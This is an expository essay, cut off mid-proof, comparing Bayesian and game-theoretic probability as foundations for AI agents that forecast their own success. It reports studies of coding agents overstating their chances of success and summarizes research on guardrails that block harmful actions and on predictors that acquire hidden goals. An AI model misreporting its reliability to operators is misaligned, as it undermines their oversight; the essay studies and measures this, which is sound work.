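# Game-theoretic probability as a foundation for reasoning in artificial agents

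## Probability as measure, as belief and as betting odds

Game-theoretic probability founds the mathematics of chance on betting. One player announces odds, another bets at those odds, and the odds lose credibility if the bettor multiplies the starting money many times over without risking bankruptcy. The usual foundation is measure theory, which assigns sizes to sets. Bayesianism, the best-known account of how a reasoner should use probabilities, treats a probability as a degree of belief and gives a rule for revising it. AI agents now estimate their own chances of success, and their developers have to decide where those estimates should come from and when to stop trusting them. The question is whether developers should build and check agents on the betting basis instead of, or alongside, the Bayesian one.

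### Counting cases and pricing bets

The measure-theoretic and betting approaches to probability both go back to letters that Pierre Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged in 1654. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009) retell one case in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles and have to stop early, when Peter needs one more round to win and Paul needs two. Fermat imagined that they play two more rounds whatever happens, listed the four equally possible results, and found that Paul wins the prize in one of them. Paul should therefore get a quarter of the prize, or 16 pistoles.

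Pascal accepted the answer but rejected the reasoning, saying that there are only three cases because a win for Peter ends the game. He worked backwards instead. If Paul wins the next round, the players are level and his position is worth 32. Before that round, he has an even chance of 32 or nothing, which is worth 16. Pascal's figure also gives a betting plan. A bettor who stakes 16 on Paul in the first round, and the resulting 32 on him in the second, ends with 64 if Paul wins both rounds and nothing otherwise. On this reading, an event has probability 1/4 if 1/4 is the fair price for a ticket that pays 1 when it happens and is otherwise worthless.

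Fermat's method grew into measure-theoretic probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov put into its standard form in 1933. The theory assigns a probability to each event, where an event is a set of possible outcomes. No probability is negative, the set of all outcomes has probability 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, the probability of rolling an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Kolmogorov also required this addition rule to hold for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, a condition called countable additivity.

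Length and mass also obey these axioms once one scales the total to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, so the axioms are not specific to chance. They also do not fix the starting numbers, so a die with a 0.9 chance of landing on six satisfies them as well as a fair one does. A user can read the numbers as long-run frequencies, degrees of belief or something else. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Probability and Finance as a Game*, count this neutrality among the reasons people have praised the framework.

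The axioms leave open what a probability is, and Bayesianism interprets it as an agent's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage were the main developers of this view in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* summarizes it as two norms. An agent's degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms, and the agent should revise them by a fixed rule, conditionalization, when it learns something.

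One can use measure-theoretic probability without the Bayesian view of probability as belief, or hold that view without the measure theory, though people often conflate them because Bayesians calculate in Kolmogorov's language. Vovk and Shafer report, in a review among the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project's *Working Papers*, that Kolmogorov himself worked out a frequentist theory of probability. De Finetti, a thoroughgoing Bayesian, opposed countable additivity. A statistician who computes a test's error rate uses measure theory without assigning a degree of belief to anything.

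The French mathematician Jean Ville revived Pascal's approach, and his 1939 dissertation brought the martingale (defined below) into mathematics. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a full theory on Ville's work in *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001), and rebuilt it in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (May 2019, according to their research group's website, the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project). In *Q&A for Glenn Shafer* (2019), Shafer calls the theory "a complement, and sometimes an alternative, to the established theory of probability".

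The two foundations give the same answers on ordinary problems, as they did for Paul's 16 pistoles. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) proved that, for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes, the betting and measure-theoretic definitions give the same number for every event that a working mathematician is likely to meet (all Borel sets and some others). *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) gives a more general result for games with finitely many rounds and leaves the infinite case open.

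The measure and betting views of probability differ partly in how much one must assume before starting. A probability measure over 20 events that each happen or fail covers 2^20 possible sequences, so specifying it takes 1,048,575 numbers. The betting game needs only the 20 forecasts that someone announced. A Bayesian can fairly reply that a short formula, such as "independent events, each with chance 0.9", generates all million numbers, but the formula is an extra assumption and may be false.

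The Bayesian tradition also uses bets, but for a different purpose. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. He argued that prices which break the axioms of probability let an opponent lock in a sure profit (a "Dutch book"). Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, calls freedom from such losses coherence and contrasts it with a stronger property, agreement with reality, which requires that an opponent who can lose only a tiny amount should not be able to make a large gain. For example, a forecaster in a desert who announces a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of dry weather every day is coherent. But a winning bet on dry weather pays ten times the stake, so an opponent who starts with 1 and bets everything on dry weather each day has 1,000 after three dry days.

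### A working vocabulary

Two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, can illustrate most of the terms. Someone picks one at random and tosses it. The *prior* is the agent's degree of belief in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, here 1/2 for each coin. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what the agent then observes. If the toss shows heads, the likelihood is 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one.

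The *posterior* is the degree of belief after the evidence, and conditionalization produces it in two steps: drop every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Before the toss, the agent gives 1/4 to "fair coin, heads", 1/4 to "fair coin, tails" and 1/2 to "two-headed coin, heads". Heads rules out the middle possibility. The remaining 1/4 and 1/2 become 1/3 and 2/3, so belief in the fair coin has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

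P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3.

The result depends on the prior. Someone who began 99% sure that the coin was fair would still be about 98% sure after the same toss.

*Misspecification* means that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose the coin is actually bent and lands heads three times in four. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, and it stays certain however many heads follow.

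A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler who has 10 and stakes 4 on a fair coin will have either 14 or 6, for an average of 10. Degrees of belief are also martingales from the believer's own standpoint. In the drawer example, the agent expects heads with probability 3/4, which would lower its belief in the fair coin to 1/3, and tails with probability 1/4, which would raise it to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which equals the prior. Bayesians and betting theorists therefore both use martingales, though for different purposes.

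In statistical testing, a *null hypothesis* is the claim being tested, such as "this coin is fair". Suppose an inspector rejects that claim whenever five tosses give five heads. A fair coin does this once in 32 tries, so the inspector raises a *false alarm*, a warning about something that is in fact sound, for about 3% of fair coins. The inspector can calculate this rate without a prior. But the chance that a particular rejected coin is crooked depends on how common crooked coins are, so calculating it requires a prior.

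*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 0.3 chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, those forecasts are calibrated. Calibration is desirable, but it does not make forecasts useful by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

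*Regret* is an agent's total loss minus the total loss of whichever rule in a fixed class turns out to have done best. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to carry an umbrella and loses 1 for each wrong decision. Over ten days, seven of them rainy, it makes four mistakes. The rule "always carry it" would have lost 3 and "never carry it" 7, so the agent's regret against these two rules is 4 − 3 = 1. An agent can have low regret and still lose a lot if every rule in the class is bad.

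### A coding agent that says 0.9

Suppose a coding agent writes patches and gives each one a 0.9 probability of passing the tests. Of the first 20 patches, 14 pass. If those probabilities were accurate, we would expect about 18 to pass. What can its operators conclude about the agent, and what should they do?

Several explanations fit the count. The agent may have been overconfident from the start, or it may be a sound forecaster that had bad luck or a hard batch of tasks. Something may also have changed halfway, such as a new library version that breaks patches which would have passed before. It also matters whether the operator decided in advance to assess the agent after patch 20, or checked after every patch and raised the question when the count looked bad. The operators could adjust the agent's forecasts downward, have a person review each patch, withdraw the agent, or carry on and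 keep counting.

Real agents make this kind of error on a larger scale. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to existing software, and had a second agent built on the same model judge each finished patch. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the judges predicted 73% success on average, but 35% of the patches succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5. Gaps that wide over 100 tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. A result of 14 out of 20 is less clear-cut, which makes it a better test of a theory.

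Newer models are also overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a strong model with openly available weights, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two models small enough for a consumer device were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. The tasks differ from those of Kaddour and colleagues, so the smaller gaps are not a measure of progress. On one task, an operator could not have told from the estimates alone which model to trust, because GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

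### Forming forecasts, checking them and acting on them

A theory of probability could serve three purposes for such an agent, which are worth keeping separate. The agent has to make a forecast for patch 21, whether 0.9 again, 0.7 or something in between. Someone has to check the forecasts by deciding whether 14 passes out of 20 discredit the figure of 0.9. Someone also has to choose an action.

A forecast can be judged good or bad regardless of how it was produced. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its chance of eventually succeeding at each step of a simulated household task. The main part of the reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this part is highest when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7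 earns an average of 0.79, while stating 0.9 earns 0.75. Training cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The training used neither a prior over hypotheses nor a bettor.

Hathidara wants such a number because at each step someone must decide whether to trust the agent's next action, have it abstain or hand the task to a person. That choice depends on losses as well as probabilities. Suppose that in the coding example a human check carries a loss of 1 and always catches a bad patch, while a failed test run carries a loss of 5. Skipping the check then has an expected loss of 0.5 if the patch has a 0.9 chance of passing, and 1.5 if the chance is 0.7. Skipping is better only when the chance is above 0.8, so here the announced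 figure and the observed frequency lead to opposite choices.

Vovk divides the roles in the same way among four players. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, Reality produces the outcomes, and Decision Maker acts on the forecasts. In a deployed system, one program might make the forecasts and choose the actions while a separate monitor acts as Skeptic.

Bayesians use a single framework to forecast, check forecasts and choose actions. The agent forecasts from the posterior, checks by comparing rival hypotheses, and picks the action with the best expected result. Savage derived an agent's probabilities and values together from its preferences among actions. Shafer and Vovk start with checking and let Forecaster get its forecasts from any source, including a Bayesian calculation. An agent built on their theory therefore still needs a way to forecast and to act, and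 it is much less obvious that betting can provide one.

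## The case for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian can use one calculation to forecast whether the coding agent's next patch will pass, judge the agent's record and decide whether to review its work. Suppose the operators start with two equally likely hypotheses: each patch passes with probability 0.9, as the agent announces, or with probability 0.7. The record of 14 passes and 6 failures has probability 0.9^14 × 0.1^6 under the first hypothesis and 0.7^14 × 0.3^6 under the second. The second number is about 22 times the first. The posterior probability that the agent is as good as it claims is therefore about 4%, and the forecast for patch 21 is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.7, or about 0.71.

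A forecast of 0.71 falls short of the 0.8 needed to justify skipping the human check, so the operators should check. Operators who began 90% sure of the agent would end 29% sure, forecast 0.76 and also check. Only those who began more than about 96% sure would skip the check. These results are the same whether the operators had planned to look after patch 20 or stopped when the count looked bad, as long as the decision to stop depended only on results they had seen, because the stopping plan multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor, which cancels.

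### Bets that lose whatever happens

Other ways of combining a prior with a record would also yield a forecast, so Bayesians need a reason for preferring theirs. The oldest reason is the Dutch book argument. Suppose the coding agent gives a patch a 0.1 chance of failing because of a syntax error, a 0.2 chance of failing for any other reason, and a 0.25 chance of failing at all. An opponent sells the agent a ticket on each of the two causes, for 0.30 in total, and buys from it a ticket on failure for 0.25. Each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. If the patch fails, the agent collects 1 and pays out 1, and if it passes, no ticket pays, so the agent loses 0.05 either way.

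The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this kind for each axiom of probability an agent might break. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees the agent a loss.

An agent can decline to bet, or may never meet an opponent able to exploit it, so many Bayesians treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The two tickets on causes together pay the same as the single ticket on failure, yet the agent has priced that payoff at both 0.30 and 0.25. This reading also has a difficulty, because the axioms require probability 1 for every logical truth. An agent that gives probability 0.5 to a mathematical statement it has not managed to prove or refute is open to a sure loss, even though its doubt may be reasonable.

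David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief. William Talbott's 2008 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title has numbers that transfer easily to the coding agent. Suppose an automated reviewer flags 20% of patches, and the agent believes that half of the flagged ones will fail. Conditionalization requires the agent to move its probability of failure to 0.5 when it sees a flag, but it plans to move to 0.6. Before the reviewer reports, an opponent sells the agent a ticket for 0.02 that pays 0.10 if there is a flag. The opponent also buys a ticket from the agent for 0.50 that pays 1 if the patch fails, with the price refunded if there is no flag. If a flag does appear, the opponent sells the agent a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the patch fails. The agent considers every price fair when it accepts it.

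| The agent's gain or loss | No flag | Flag, patch fails | Flag, patch passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on a flag | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Sells the refundable ticket on failure | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buys a ticket on failure after the flag | 0 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If the flag appears, the agent buys back at 0.60 what it sold at 0.50. The small ticket on the flag makes the agent's net loss the same whether or not the flag appears. In general, this sure loss is the gap between the planned and the correct posterior, multiplied by the probability of the evidence, which here gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

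The opponent needs to know the agent's plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen objected that a reasoner without a fixed plan can't be exploited this way, and Vovk's alternative, in which beliefs evolve like the prices in a prediction market, needs no such plan. A deployed program is easier to exploit than a person, since an opponent with a copy of the code can find out how it will respond. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found a more awkward problem. If the things an agent might learn overlap, an opponent can exploit even an agent that conditionalizes. Suppose it will learn either that module A works or that module B works, and both could be true. Either message raises its belief that both work, so the opponent can foresee the rise and bet on it. A Bayesian can fix this by having the agent condition on having received that exact message, but then the agent needs probabilities for every message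 it might have received.

### From preferences to actions

A Dutch book involves money, but agents also care about other things. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts instead from preferences between actions, where an action is anything that leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. Suppose an agent can choose between winning a prize if patch 21 passes and winning the same prize if patch 22 passes. If it prefers the first, it considers patch 21 more likely to pass. Savage's axioms require that the agent can rank any two actions and that its rankings don't run in a circle. If two actions have the same result in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle").

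Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the full set of axioms behaves as if it had one probability P(s) for each state s and one utility U, a number for how much it wants each outcome, and always chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s), summed over all states s.

The probabilities in this formula are the same ones that conditionalization updates, so one theory can cover forecasting, checking and acting. The theory can also be used to calculate the value of information. At a forecast of 0.71, the operators' best choice is to pay 1 for a human check. If a quick test could reveal whether the patch will fail, they would need the human check only 29% of the time, so the test is worth up to 0.71.

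### A guarantee that needs no true model

The axioms do not make an agent's probabilities accurate, as the forecaster in the desert showed. Bayesians have a separate guarantee of accuracy, which requires no assumptions about how the data arise.

The guarantee concerns log loss, which is −ln p for each outcome, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome. An agent that gives the patch a 0.9 probability of passing loses 0.11 if it passes and 2.30 if it fails. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the total loss over a sequence x is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to x as a whole.

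A Bayesian mixture starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one, k, a prior weight w_k. If hypothesis k assigns probability P_k(x) to the sequence, the mixture assigns it

M(x) = w_1 P_1(x) + w_2 P_2(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so M(x) is at least w_k P_k(x) for every k. Taking −ln of both sides gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of hypothesis k + ln(1/w_k).

An agent that forecasts from its posterior and conditions on each outcome has exactly the mixture's loss, because the probabilities it assigns to the successive outcomes multiply to M(x). The inequality holds on every sequence, including one an adversary picks.

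On the 20 patches, the 0.9 hypothesis has a total loss of 15.29 and the 0.7 hypothesis has 12.22. The equal-weight mixture has a total loss of 12.87, which is 0.65 more than the better hypothesis and within the limit of ln 2 = 0.69. The limit grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, it is 13.8, or 0.0014 per forecast over 10,000 patches.

This bound applies only to regret under log loss, so when every hypothesis is false, an agent that relies on the mixture can still choose bad actions even if the mixture has low regret.

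### When forecasts merge with the truth

Bayesians can prove more if they assume more. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered an agent with probabilities P in a world that produces data according to probabilities Q. They assumed that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event to which P gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under Q. In other words, the agent has not ruled out anything that could really happen. They proved that, with Q-probability 1,

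the largest value of |P(A | x_1, …, x_n) − Q(A | x_1, …, x_n)| over all events A tends to 0 as n grows.

The events A include statements about the whole infinite future as well as the next outcome, so the agent eventually assigns nearly the right probability to all of them at once. Two agents with different priors will also come to agree if each satisfies the condition.

A mixture satisfies the condition whenever it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight, however small. The condition can fail even in simple cases, such as when an agent spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1, and the coin is exactly fair. The agent's forecasts for the next toss approach 1/2, but no matter how many tosses it sees, it gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. The true probability of that event is 1, so the agent's probabilities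 for the whole future never merge with the true ones.

### A mixture over every computable hypothesis

An agent could try to avoid leaving out the true hypothesis by including every possible one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with a weight of about 2^−L for a program L bits long. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, which reflects a preference for simple explanations. By the log-loss bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of an L-bit hypothesis by at most L × ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program this limit is about 693, however long the sequence continues. The choice of programming language changes the weights only by a constant factor, since a fixed program can translate one language into another.

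No computer can run this mixture. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs would eventually produce the observed data, and there is no general method for telling which programs run forever. A proof by contradiction rules out any other way of computing the mixture. Suppose a program could calculate the mixture's forecasts for a sequence of zeros and ones. A second program could then call the first before each step and output whichever digit the mixture gave the lower probability. The mixture would lose at least ln 2 on every digit, so its total loss would grow without limit. But the second program is a computable hypothesis that predicts its own output perfectly, so the mixture's total loss on that output cannot exceed a fixed number.

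Solomonoff's mixture is therefore an ideal against which to compare real agents. A practical agent has to choose a smaller set of hypotheses, so it again risks leaving out the true one.

### Coherence in language models

In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) argues that probability is an excellent core language for AI. His case rests on Dutch books, decision theory and Cox's theorem, which shows that, under certain assumptions, probability is the only sound extension of logic to degrees of plausibility. He acknowledges that exact inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. His remedy is the probabilistic circuit, a network whose restricted structure allows exact conditioning in a few passes.

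Researchers can test how closely language models follow Bayes' rule, even though the models are not built as Bayesian reasoners. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of related political, economic and social events. They also invented a world of fictional proteins, in which a model runs simulated experiments and updates its beliefs about which class a protein belongs to. They then compared the model's posterior with the correct one. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct posterior exactly in the simpler worlds and, when they could run code, came close even where no formula for the posterior exists.

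Problems that state all the numbers are easier than those in which a model must infer something unstated, such as whether a news source is careful. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models problems of the second kind. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it is not. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability that the source is careful. The average gap was under 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was 0.37 in log-odds, or roughly 9 points for a probability near one half. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

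These gaps are useful even when nobody is betting against the agent. In every model Potash tested, answers with large gaps were also less accurate, with average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of coherent answers. This is partly because, when two ways of reaching the same probability give very different results, at least one must be wrong. An operator can therefore catch some bad forecasts before any outcome is known. Passing the check is weaker evidence about accuracy. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the true probability by about four times as much as they differed from each other.

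### Bounding the risk of harm

The most ambitious use of the Bayesian view in AI safety is a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how such a program could bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. The obvious method, averaging over the posterior, can hide a danger. If a theory with 98% of the weight puts the chance of harm at 0.001, and a theory with 2% puts it at 0.5, the average is only 0.011, even though the true probability is 0.5 if the second theory is right.

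Their solution is to consult the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They first prove that the true theory remains plausible. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, the expected next value of W is never more than its present value, so W behaves like the money of a gambler whose odds are fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.0005.

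The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, that theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the highest harm probability that any listed theory assigns is at least as high as the true one. The central step of this Bayesian proposal is a theorem about betting, which is some evidence that an agent's developers need not choose between the two foundations.

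Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The guardrail rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. The guarantee applies only when α is very small. With the experiment's 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00005. Even a perfect guardrail needs a strict threshold, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 chance of harm, will cause harm at least once with probability 0.93.

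The bound also requires the true theory to have positive prior weight, and calculating the posteriors for a realistic world is an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes the guardrail in a larger proposal for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. Because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability 0, it could also refuse questions whose premise is too improbable.

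In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. They would train a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. They would record most text in the training data as "someone claimed X" and treat "X is true" as a separate hypothesis, so that the network learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

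Their safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss, before training favors some over others. The other is the factor by which training could raise that fraction. For illustration, if the fraction were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The 2026 paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them.

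The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound limits harm under the true theory, assuming the prior includes that theory. The theorem therefore cannot help if the data and prior fail to reveal a hazard. It guards against a predictor that has acquired hidden goals but does not address honest mistakes.

### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Some AI researchers have used Dutch books and similar schemes to predict what advanced AI will be like. They argue that competent systems will not let others exploit them, so they will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximized expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) disputes each step.

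No exploitation argument supports continuity, one of the axioms he examines. Continuity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to accept a small enough risk of C in exchange for a chance of A. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of C, which may be unwise but does not guarantee a loss.

Avoiding exploitation may also not be worth the effort. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in fiercely competitive markets. An exploitable agent loses nothing until someone exploits it, whereas satisfying the axioms takes computation that the agent could use for something else, such as understanding the stock market better.

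Bales also points out that any behavior can be described as if it maximized expected utility. An agent seems irrational if it pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. But it can still be described as maximizing expected utility if we say that it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third.

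A Bayesian can accept most of this, because Bales asks what AI systems will be like, whereas a developer has to decide what to build. If the developer specifies a prior and a utility function, those choices constrain the agent's behavior. Someone who doubts continuity can use one of the formal theories that omit it. Bales himself expects pressure for competence to push systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often.

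A more serious objection is that no real agent has the computing power to consider every hypothesis. But the log-loss bound still holds with fewer hypotheses, and it holds whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the agent. If an agent considers only a thousand hypotheses, equally weighted at the start, its total log loss will never exceed that of the best one by more than 6.9 nats.

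## The case for probability as a betting game

The log-loss bound compares an agent with its own hypotheses, so an agent can satisfy it and still forecast badly if all of those hypotheses are bad. The betting view compares forecasts with outcomes directly and, like the bound, it needs no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

### The game, move by move

For yes-or-no outcomes, Skeptic starts with capital K_0 = 1. Each round n = 1, 2, … has three moves, and every player sees all the moves before its own:

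1. Forecaster announces a probability p_n between 0 and 1.
2. Skeptic announces a number of tickets, s_n.
3. Reality announces y_n, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Each ticket costs p_n and pays y_n, so Skeptic's capital becomes

K_n = K_{n−1} + s_n(y_n − p_n).

s_n need not be a whole number, and a negative s_n means Skeptic sells tickets. Skeptic must choose bets that keep K_n at 0 or above whatever Reality does.

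Suppose the coding agent plays Forecaster and announces 0.9 for every patch, while a monitor plays Skeptic. With a capital of 1, the monitor can sell at most 10 tickets, because it loses 0.1 on each if the patch passes. Say it always sells 20/9 tickets per unit of capital. A pass then multiplies its capital by 7/9 and a failure multiplies it by 3. After 14 passes and 6 failures, in any order, the monitor has (7/9)^14 × 3^6, or about 21.6.

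The Bayesian operators computed the same ratio when they compared a pass rate of 0.7 with one of 0.9. The monitor's bets pay 0.7/0.9 on a pass and 0.3/0.1 on a failure, which is how someone who believed the pass rate was 0.7 would bet. The Bayesian uses the ratio to shift belief from one hypothesis to the other, while the betting theorist uses it to measure how badly the forecasts of 0.9 have done, which doesn't require anyone to believe in 0.7.

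### Probability as a starting stake

The *upper probability* of an event is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of reaching 1 if the event happens, without ever risking debt. Suppose the agent will announce 0.9 for each of the next two patches, and the event is that at least one fails. Skeptic can start with 0.19 and sell 0.9 of a ticket on the first patch. If the patch fails, Skeptic has 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1 and stops. If it passes, Skeptic has 0.1 left and sells one ticket on the second patch, ending with 1 if that patch fails and 0 if it passes. No smaller starting capital is enough, so the upper probability is 0.19.

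The *lower probability* of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen. Skeptic needs 0.81 to be sure of reaching 1 if both patches pass, so the lower probability of a failure is also 0.19. When the upper and lower probabilities are equal, their shared value is the event's ordinary probability.

Upper and lower probabilities need not match, because Forecaster may price some payoffs and not others. Suppose each patch changes a program's running time by x seconds, where x is between −1 and 1, and Forecaster says only that a ticket paying x is worth 0. To bet that a patch slows the program by at least half a second, Skeptic can start with 2/3 and take 2/3 of a ticket, which leaves 2/3 × (1 + x). That is at least 1 if x is 1/2 or more, and it is never negative. With less starting money, Skeptic would either end up with less than 1 at x = 1/2 or risk debt at x = −1, so the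 upper probability of such a slowdown is 2/3. The lower probability is 0, because Forecaster's price is compatible with patches that never change the running time.

Frongillo also works out the payoff x³ in this game. Skeptic can cover it by starting with 1/4 and buying 3/4 of a ticket, since 1/4 + 3x/4 is at least x³ throughout the range. By symmetry, the lower price is −1/4. Only payoffs of the form a + bx have a single price.

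Advocates of the betting view often say that one of its advantages is that nobody has to supply a full distribution. Frongillo thinks this comparison with measure theory is often unfair, because many measure-theoretic theorems also assume only an average and hold for every distribution with that average. But those theorems tend to leave the set of distributions unstated, while the game specifies exactly which bets Forecaster has offered.

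### Ville's inequality

If the forecasts are right, a bettor who cannot go into debt is unlikely to get rich. Suppose that, given the past, the event in round n really has probability p_n. The average of s_n(y_n − p_n) is then 0, so Skeptic's capital is a martingale. Let Skeptic stop betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. The expected capital after N rounds is still 1. Since the capital is never negative, and is at least 1/α whenever Skeptic has hit the target,

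1 ≥ (1/α) × P(capital has reached 1/α by round N).

The probability of hitting the target is therefore at most α. This holds for every N, so it also holds if the game never ends.

For the coding agent, this means that if 0.9 is the right probability for every patch, the chance that the monitor's capital ever reaches 21.6 is at most 1/21.6, or about 4.6%. The monitor must fix each bet before it sees the outcome, so a developer who looks at 14 passes out of 20 and then works out what a bet at 0.7 would have earned has not tested the 0.9 probability.

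This bound also has a version inside the game that does not assume the forecasts are right. Whatever strategy Skeptic uses, the upper probability that it turns a capital of 1 into 1/α is at most α, because Skeptic could start with α, multiply every bet by α and stop betting once its capital reaches 1.

Ville also proved a converse, which Shafer (2006) uses in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability* to link betting with ordinary statistical tests. For any event whose probability is below 1/C, Skeptic has a strategy that turns 1 into C if the event happens. The coin inspector who rejects fairness after five heads in five tosses could instead start with 1, bet everything on heads each time, and have 32 after the fifth head. So a betting strategy can replace any test that rejects a hypothesis because an unlikely event happened.

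### The law of large numbers as a strategy

Under the usual strong law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin tends to one half with probability 1. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, replace "with probability 1" by a statement about money. Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and guarantees that either the average of y_i − p_i tends to 0 or Skeptic's capital grows without limit.

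The proof consists of the strategy itself. Skeptic opens an account and in each round buys ε tickets per unit of money in it, for some ε between 0 and 1/2. If the account starts with 1, then after n rounds it holds

(1 + ε(y_1 − p_1)) × … × (1 + ε(y_n − p_n)).

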